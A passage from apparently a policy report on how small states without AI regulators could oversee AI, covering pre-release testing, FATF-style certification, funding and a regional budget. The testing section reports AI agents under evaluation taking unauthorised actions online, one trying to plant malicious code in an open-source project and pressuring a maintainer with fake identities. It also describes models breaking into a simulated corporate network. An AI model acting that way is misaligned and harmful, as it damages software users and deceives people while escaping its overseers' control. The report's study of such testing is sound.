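| Investigating harm | No, and it may also need a foreign developer's cooperation |
| Overseeing data centres | No, but a state with no large ones has little to oversee |

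A model behaves in much the same way wherever its developer offers it, so there is little point in 193 governments each testing whether it can help build a weapon. But the United Nations panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. An evaluator in London may also not think to test for the panel's example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money and a local language.

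Supervising how AI is used depends more on local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment afterwards. A foreign laboratory could test how accurately the software reads an image of the eye, but only someone in the country can find out whether clinics act on the result. Similarly, the supervisor of a bank that uses AI to approve loans has to know which customers the bank turns away and why.

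These checks do not necessarily require an AI regulator. A health ministry can inspect hospital software and a central bank can examine a lending model, if each has the legal power to ask for records and someone who understands the system. Government use of AI is harder to supervise, since the ministry that bought a system may be the only body able to review it.

The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already run public databases of AI incidents. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. A failure of the same product in Port Moresby would not trigger a report under that rule. Unless a local office collects such cases, the developer and foreign regulators may never hear of them.

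An investigator also needs powers that a foreign body cannot exercise, such as summoning witnesses and seizing records. If the cause lies in the model itself, the investigator will need information from a company that may have no office in the country.

Data centres need local oversight because they use so much electricity and water. A government may also want to know who is renting large amounts of computing power and what they are using it for. Few small states face this question yet. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

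### What the UK's cyber tests took

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models in late 2026 show why pre-release testing is hard to copy. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body, but AISI still needed outside help and a company's permission for these tests.

The test, Zero Energy, was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. It imitated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, protected by measures such as encrypted traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The model started on a computer with network access but no login details, and had to recover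 a scrambled copy of the password for the research section's main administrator account.

AISI had already seen a model complete an easier range in April. The new range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

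| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

At median costs, the 23 successful model runs would have cost less than $7,000 in total, which is less than the IMF paid for one day of an unusually expensive advisory visit. A small state could afford that, but it would struggle to find specialists like those who spent five months building the network, and it would need them again soon. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer, but the models beat it the first time.

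The tests also depended on OpenAI. Between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute had access to a version without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Only the developer can provide such access, and AISI has no legal power to demand it. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days. If Britain can lose access, a country with no testing team and little diplomatic weight has almost no chance of getting it on its own.

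Testing can be dangerous too. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute disclosed the incident and set out to change its practices, as Wählisch recounts. A new institute with a handful of staff could easily make a similar mistake and might not notice.

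Other countries can read AISI's results for free, but they have to work out how the results apply to their own networks. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and some Windows protections were turned off for technical reasons. An error in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the range had none of the old, forgotten systems found in most real networks. A ministry with outdated software and no security team might be easier to break into than Zero Energy was, but AISI's tests can't establish whether it is, so someone in the country has to check.

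A small institute could still do useful work. In a paper for the network, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and to try quick, light tests before deeper ones. For a country like Kenya, that might mean testing how a popular chatbot handles health questions in Kiswahili before a ministry recommends it.

### Kenya, Germany and Nauru

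Kenya has been in the institutes' network since it began in 2024, although it had no testing laboratory comparable to Britain's when it joined. Kenya gives the network access to languages and conditions that the other members know less well. In 2025, for example, Kiswahili was one of ten languages in a joint test of how well models' safeguards work outside English. Kenya's government also published a national AI strategy in March 2025.

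The clearest example of enforcement in Kenya came under an ordinary privacy law. Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. The project aimed to tell humans from AI online, and about 350,000 Kenyans signed up. In May 2023 the country's data protection office told the company behind the project to stop collecting scans, but the company continued until the government suspended the project that August. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the data had been collected unlawfully and ordered its deletion under the office's supervision.

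Kenya could do this without an AI law because it had a data protection act, an office to apply it and a court willing to enforce it. Still, the first order did not stop the scanning, and the ruling took almost two more years. The case was fairly simple because the company had staff and equipment in Kenya and anyone could see what they were doing. A faulty lending model run from abroad would be much harder to investigate.

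Even a large, rich state may start late. Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI safety and security institute only on 8 June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" body that begins with staff from two existing agencies, the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. The government has not settled the institute's permanent legal form, and four cities are competing to host it. France similarly combined four existing organisations.

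The German institute will have no regulatory role. Interest groups argued that developers would cooperate more readily with a body that could not punish them. Wählisch worries that without a formal route from evaluation to action, such an institute may uncover serious risks without anything changing. Germany can separate evaluation from enforcement because its market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the AI Act. A state outside the EU that copied only the institute would have no regulator to act on its advice.

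Nauru does not appear to have any office responsible for AI, and it would be hard to justify creating one for so few people. Other countries already do some of the work. Australian officials supervise the island's bank agency and would examine any AI it uses to approve loans or flag suspicious payments. Nauru can also use the published results of foreign model tests. It has little land or fresh water for a large data centre.

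Nauru's gap is in overseeing the government's own use of AI and in handling complaints. If a ministry bought a system to sort visa applications, people it wrongly rejected could go to court but might have no ombudsman to turn to. The already stretched Department of Justice would probably have to review the system. Nauru needs one or two people who can ask a supplier the right questions, and it may have to borrow them from elsewhere.

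### Does the gap matter if the developers are elsewhere?

One argument that the gap matters little is that few countries build advanced AI. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate the makers of nearly nine in ten notable models. If they did this well, everyone else would benefit, as passengers everywhere benefit when a country certifies aircraft properly.

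This argument is strong for the most dangerous capabilities. A safeguard that OpenAI builds into its model protects people in Nauru as well as in California, and a regulator in Nauru could do nothing comparably effective. But the argument assumes that the two governments will act, and that they will do so for everyone's benefit. The US institute has no general power to block a release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its mission more towards American competitiveness. The September request to withhold models from Britain suggests that Washington puts its own access first.

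The argument is weaker for harm that depends on how people use a model. Criminals can use AI to defraud people in a country with no developers, and a hospital there can buy a poor product. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage.

Open-weight models make the gap more serious. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so a government or company can adapt it to a local language and keep sensitive data in the country. But users can also remove the safeguards. The developer cannot see what they are doing or withdraw the model, so enforcement falls to the country where the user is.

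These open models are behind the best closed ones, but perhaps not for long. In 2025, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, and its later tests found a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the closed models' most recent gains. If they do, states could have less than a year after a result like Zero Energy before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no working safeguards. States can't create a regulator in that time, but they can fix the weakest government networks.

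### Have firms or computing moved to lax jurisdictions?

The best evidence of movement concerns computing. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, drawn also by cheaper land and power. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on American chips that US export controls kept out of China. In both cases rules in one country pushed computing into another, but the rules concerned energy and trade rather than the safety of models.

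The UN's drugs and crime office reported in 2025 that Asian scam syndicates, which increasingly use AI to deceive their victims, were spreading into Africa, South America and the Pacific islands as police put pressure on them elsewhere. These groups look for places with weak police and corruptible officials, so an AI law alone would do little to keep them away.

Leading developers show much less sign of relocating. When they object to a rule, they have tended to withhold a product. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It did not need to relocate, since it was already in the United States, which has no general federal law on AI safety. For the same reason, the concentration of developers there is weak evidence of how they would respond to strict rules at home.

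An AI developer would find it difficult at present to move to a small state. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of power, scarce engineers and advanced chips, and single suppliers hold at least 80% of the market at several steps of the supply chain. The United States can attach conditions to the export of those chips, so the developer would still depend on American approval after moving.

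Running a finished open-weight model takes far less equipment than training one, and a company could offer one from almost anywhere. A state that sells registrations to foreign companies, as Nauru does for ships, could attract such a business without having anyone able to inspect it. This is a plausible risk but not an established pattern. Other governments might not notice the first cases, because there is no common register of AI companies or large computing sites.

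## How could AI standards reach states without a regulator?

A state without an AI regulator could ask an international body to inspect firms for it, build an office with donors' money, share one with its neighbours, or rely on tests and disclosures from abroad. Most governments can use only foreign tests and disclosures today, and they still need someone at home to read the results and act on them. The UN wants $3 billion for AI capacity in developing countries, but there is no public figure for contributions. A regional body for fifteen states would need far less, about $3.6 million a year on the assumptions below. FATF's history is a good guide to running such a body but a weaker guide to making states comply, because AI has no close equivalent of the pressure foreign banks apply.

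### Certifying a country's oversight

The proposal closest to the FATF model comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work in four steps:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with national regulators.
2. The organisation assesses countries, not companies. It checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them, probably with a test of results like FATF's eleven outcomes.
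3. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling those countries advanced chips.
4. In the strictest version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

Under many international agreements, each government hopes another will take on the burden of punishing offenders. The fourth step addresses this weakness because a government would have to change its own law to avoid punishing them. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a country with a large market left, others might follow.

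They do not settle who would run the organisation. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership that includes companies. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

The paper's example of a standard has three licences: one for each very large model, one for the firms that train such models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The model licence would start at 10^24 computing operations in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26, a hundred times higher. The paper treats its figure as provisional, and the difference suggests how quickly a technical threshold can become outdated.

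Small states could not maintain a regulator able to do this work, so the organisation would inspect firms for any state that asked. The table shows how the work might be divided. Its last column is partly inferred from the proposal.

| Task | What the organisation could do | What the state would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Advise on a text | Pass the law and keep it current |
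| Inspection | Examine firms and data centres | Give the inspectors a legal right of entry |
| Penalties | Report a breach | Fine the firm or withdraw its licence |
| Trade rules | Publish the list of certified countries | Apply the restrictions to imports and exports |

Nauru has no AI developers or large data centres, so it would have almost nothing to license. Its hardest task would be enforcing the trade rules. A customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified country's AI helped to design a machine part, and most software never passes through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. If certification required every state to apply the trade rules, the smallest states could fail certification because they could not police other countries' AI.

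The best argument for certification is that it lets many states share one expensive team of inspectors while keeping their own legal powers. A small country that wanted to host a data centre could show foreign customers that an independent body had checked it. The trade restrictions would also give governments a reason to keep up their oversight after the first inspection.

The evidence from FATF is weaker than the proposal suggests. Trager and colleagues point out that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but those figures measure technical compliance. Members of the regional bodies had earned good ratings for effectiveness only 14% of the time. An AI regime could produce the same gap, with states certified mostly on the basis of laws that nobody applies.

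The main objection is that the threat of lost trade affects states that sell AI or want advanced chips. Most states without a regulator mainly buy AI products, so they have few AI exports to lose. The proposal also concentrates on the most powerful models, so a certified country might still have nobody checking the software its hospitals use, although the paper says the proposal could be extended.

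Governments would also have to agree on a standard first. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety and said new institutions would be necessary (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take this up. Trager and colleagues had hoped states would agree on a regime's structure within six months of a summit.

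If the great powers cannot agree, a smaller group could start without them. That would be quicker, but it might leave poorer states choosing between rival groups. China is already recruiting developing countries for its own AI cooperation organisation (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

### Help from the UN and individual donors

Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments asked mainly for help with capacity. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

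Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants called for more computing power, data, skills and institutional capacity, including the capacity to govern AI. The next session is in New York in May 2027. Small states can ask for help there, but the Dialogue has no inspectors or grants to offer them.

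Outside funding is supposed to pay for AI capacity in states that lack it. In 2024 UN members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to finance this capacity through voluntary contributions. The United Nations published the options in July 2025, taking into account an earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI. The aim is for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In February 2026 Guterres told an AI summit in New Delhi that the fund's target was $3 billion.

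The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, marks this commitment as completed because the Secretary-General submitted the report, but in early December 2026 there was still no public total for money pledged or paid.

A global fund could reach states that no rich country has a particular reason to help, and it could pay for several years of work at once. But it would be raising money at a bad time. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN was at risk of "imminent financial collapse", and *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes a sharp fall in development aid. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked at the Dialogue for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*).

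Even a well-financed fund might do little for oversight. Guterres described its purpose as developing skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries. A minister choosing between a computing centre and two inspectors would probably choose the computing centre, which creates jobs and can be opened with a public ceremony. Donors could avoid this by setting aside a fixed share of the fund for regulators.

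UNESCO offers a more modest option, an assessment of how prepared a country is to apply the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. A national team and an outside expert review the country's laws, economy, education, infrastructure and social conditions, and then recommend next steps. By 2025 more than 70 countries had started or completed an assessment. Chile was among the first, and its government updated its national AI policy and introduced an AI bill in 2024.

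These assessments are cheap, and a government can begin one before it has any AI officials. They can also stop it from copying a foreign law that its ministries could not apply. But governments don't have to act on the findings. The assessments produce no rating for a foreign company to look up, and there is no follow-up process like FATF's. Chile's experience is weak evidence of what an assessment would achieve in Haiti, because Chile already had capable lawyers and an active AI policy. Funding is also uncertain. The European Commission gave UNESCO €4 million to help with this work in poorer countries, but the United States, which pays about 8% of UNESCO's budget, is due to leave at the end of December.

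Individual donors have promised larger sums. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other partners announced an £80 million programme called AI for Development, mainly for Africa. One of its goals was to help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI, but most of its work concerns research and local uses of the technology. Existing safety institutes can also help directly, as they did by including Kiswahili in a joint test with Kenya. Their staff know how to design tests, a skill few aid agencies have. However, they work for their own governments first, and Britain's institute has had to respond to new models within days, so a small state cannot count on borrowing them for a year.

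### Regional work in Southeast Asia and Africa

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) declared in October 2025 that it would set up an AI safety network (ASEAN, 2025). The network's functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The plan includes a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025).

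In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports. The leaders had left ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it. ASEAN has not published a staff list, a budget or any test results from the network.

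The network could be valuable because ASEAN's members differ so much in capacity. Singapore has a safety institute and Vietnam has an AI law, while Laos and Timor-Leste have few specialists of any kind. A Singaporean evaluator could test a model in Lao with help from officials in Vientiane, and both governments would learn something. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and plans to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together (Goh 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*).

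ASEAN works by consensus and has no power to enforce AI rules in its member states. The network will probably advise and coordinate, like most of the regional aviation bodies, and leave decisions to each government. That may be enough for Singapore, but it would help Laos much less unless the secretariat had staff to send there.

The region's best-documented AI programme, AI Ready ASEAN, teaches the public. It began with $5 million from Google's philanthropic arm, has reached 11 million people and will now focus on about 1.7 million students, according to Gadgets Magazine's *AI READY ASEAN REACHES 11 MILLION PEOPLE AND LAUNCHES ITS NEXT PHASE* (2026). Its short courses may help people spot AI scams, but they don't give people the power to demand records from the companies behind the scams.

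The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, with a plan that runs to 2030. The Union asked its members to write national policies and build institutions, but the strategy does not create a continental inspectorate. In April 2025, governments meeting in Kigali backed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. That is twenty times the UN's target, and most of the money would go on infrastructure, skills and businesses.

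African states could build on organisations they already have. GIABA is a specialised secretariat that uses the administration of a regional economic community, and an AI unit could do the same. It would also share the community's problems, including members that pay late or leave.

The table compares the sums announced with what each had produced for AI oversight by early December 2026.

| Programme | Sum announced | Money paid | Result for oversight |
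|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion target | No public figure | A report on financing options |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | €4 million from the European Commission | No public breakdown | Assessments started or completed in more than 70 countries |
| AI for Development | £80 million | No public figure for regulators | Aims to help at least ten countries with rules |
| ASEAN AI safety network | None | No public figure | A declaration and a host city |
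| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion target | No public figure | None reported |

### Using foreign tests and disclosures

A government can start relying on foreign regulatory work without a treaty or a new fund. Suppose the health ministry in Papua New Guinea wants to buy a chatbot that advises rural nurses, and the seller built it on a large American model. The ministry could learn something about that model through three foreign laws.

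| Law | What anyone can read | What goes to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
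| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models |

The ministry could learn from the Californian documents which catastrophic risks the developer looks for, what it would do if it found one, and whether outsiders took part in the assessment. The ministry could compare these with any tests Britain's AI Security Institute had published. If the developer had released a new model without the required report, the ministry would have good reason to ask questions.

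The ministry would learn much less about whether the chatbot gives nurses good advice. SB 53 addresses events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and a wrong dose in one clinic is far below that threshold. Developers also don't have to report how well the model works in Tok Pisin, and they may remove trade secrets and security details from the reports they publish. The company selling the chatbot might be too small for either American law to cover.

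Incident reports would be more useful, but the public cannot read them. California will publish only an anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027. Its law lets officials share reports with other parts of California's government and with the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators. The EU's law does allow the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement, but a state with no regulator has nobody to sign one. A regional body might sign for several states if they gave it the legal authority.

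The EU will also require providers to register many high-risk systems in a public database and to give buyers instructions for using them. Papua New Guinea could ask for the same instructions when it buys a product also sold in Europe, but it would have to write this into the contract because European law does not protect a clinic in Port Moresby.

A medicines regulator that relies on another authority's review can confirm that the pills it imports are the ones reviewed. This is harder for AI because a chatbot's seller may change the underlying model overnight, and the new version can behave differently. Even when the model stays the same, the seller's instructions and safeguards affect its answers. The contract should therefore name the version, require notice of any change and let the ministry test the product again.

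The ministry would still need one person to read the foreign documents and a few nurses to try the chatbot on realistic cases, but this is much less work than testing the whole model. The main drawback of reliance is that the foreign authority chooses what to ask. If California narrowed its law, Papua New Guinea would lose information without having had a say.

### A budget for fifteen states

A regional AI body could read these documents once for all its members. The illustrative budget below assumes fifteen small or poor states, none with a frontier developer, that share an office in a moderately expensive capital. The body advises on purchases, tests products in local languages, collects incident reports and helps national officials investigate harm. It does not test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

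Five of its 18 staff are engineers and evaluators. The others are a director, four country advisers, three incident investigators, two lawyers and three administrators.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 5 people at $150,000 each, including benefits | $750,000 |
| Other staff | 13 people at $100,000 each, including benefits | $1,300,000 |
| Country visits | Two a year to each state, by two people for a week, at $6,000 per person | $360,000 |
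| Computing | Access to models, cloud services and secure storage | $200,000 |
| Outside experts | 200 days at $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Local-language tests | 15 languages at $10,000 each | $150,000 |
| Annual meeting and training | Three officials from each state at $3,000 each | $135,000 |
| Office, insurance and audit | 10% of staff costs | $205,000 |
| Contingency | 10% of everything above | $330,000 |
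| **Total** | | **$3,630,000** |

This comes to $242,000 per state. Members would also need their own officials to use the advice. Two in each country, at an assumed $30,000 each, would add $900,000 in total and bring the full cost to about $4.5 million. The budget excludes the one-time cost of setting up the office.

Pay and travel are the least certain assumptions. FATF's staff cost an average of €154,000 each in Paris, so $100,000 seems reasonable for a cheaper city. Good AI engineers can earn far more than $150,000, and doubling that figure would add about $900,000 to the total, including extra overheads and contingency. The IMF's evaluators put the extra cost of a one-week visit at about $15,000 per person. Using that estimate would add another $600,000. With both changes, the body would cost $5.1 million a year.

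Either figure is small compared with the sums announced. Ten such bodies would cost $36 million a year, a little over 1% of the UN fund's target, and could cover 150 states, nearly all of those that now have neither an institute nor an AI law.

The members might still struggle to pay. With equal dues, Nauru would pay about $19 per inhabitant and Papua New Guinea about two cents. Dues based on GDP would be fairer, but among fifteen poor states even the largest would have little to spare. Donors would probably have to provide most of the money, and the body should ask them for commitments of at least five years. Otherwise it could lose its engineers whenever a grant was late.

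The proposed regional body would have 1.2 staff per member, about twice the ratio at MONEYVAL or the APG. It would need the extra people because it would do practical work for its members as well as assess them. Even so, losing two of its five engineers would stop much of the testing.

### Does the comparison with FATF hold?

FATF started with rules that its members had agreed on. AI has many principles and several competing laws, but nothing as specific and widely accepted as FATF's 40 Recommendations. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports concern in the Geneva discussions that regional approaches were drifting further apart. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets priorities for safety research (GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*), but it does not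 specify which powers a government's inspectors need.

A few founding states wrote FATF's first Recommendations, and other states accepted them later. An AI standard could also start without worldwide agreement, with a few duties that do not depend on settling how to make models safe. Each state could name an office to receive incident reports, give its existing regulators the right to see records, and keep a list of the AI systems its ministries use. Singapore's Tan Kiat How sees common ground on evaluation and incident reporting even among countries with different rules (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). That common ground is a reasonable place to start, although FATF's founders had more similar interests than the United States and China have on AI.

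The lack of pressure to adopt AI standards is a more serious problem. A government that ignores FATF risks slower payments and nervous investors, because nearly every country needs foreign banks. A country with weak AI oversight can usually buy the same chatbots as other countries, because companies have little reason to refuse, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

Supporters of certification would reply that the few countries and companies that control advanced chips and the best closed models could withhold them. This could work against a government that wanted to host large data centres with no safeguards. It would be harsh and probably counterproductive for a country that only wants software for its clinics, because its hospitals would lose good products and criminals there would still have open models.

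A regional AI body would do better to offer benefits than to copy the FATF's grey list. Members that kept a working office at home could receive early incident warnings, share confidential test results and get help with contracts. A government might ignore this offer, as some have ignored free training on money laundering. But the offer would not punish a country for lacking staff, and the most persuasive complaint about the grey list was that it did.

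AI also changes too fast for evaluations every seven years or so. A report on which models a country's banks were using could be out of date before a plenary adopted it. In July the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)).

Regulatory institutions change more slowly than AI technology. A finding about whether a health ministry can inspect software and has ever done so is still useful after two years. Evaluators could check these powers every few years and review the technical work annually. There is a precedent in aviation, where ICAO moved from periodic audits to continuous monitoring. The standard could also keep its technical thresholds in an annex, so that experts could update them without reopening the whole text. Small states would need laws that adopt the updates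 automatically, or they could fall behind, as the Eastern Caribbean states did in aviation. But some parliaments will object to giving foreigners that much influence.

Finally, most AI expertise is in companies. FATF can borrow bank supervisors and prosecutors from its members, but few governments employ people who can examine a frontier model. Even Britain's institute depends on developers for access to their models. An AI body might miss problems unless it hired from these companies, but doing so might make it slow to criticise them.

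Other regulators have also had to learn from industry. ICAO uses industry experts on its technical panels, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has let only a few trusted staff see secret information from governments. Trager and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI but would leave inspection of the most advanced firms to the firms' home governments. Small states would then have to trust those governments' inspections of the most dangerous models.

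This shortage matters less for the work that small states must do themselves, because that work depends more on local knowledge. Staff at OpenAI, for example, are unlikely to know which borrowers in Port Moresby lack identity papers or which clinics lose their internet connection every afternoon.
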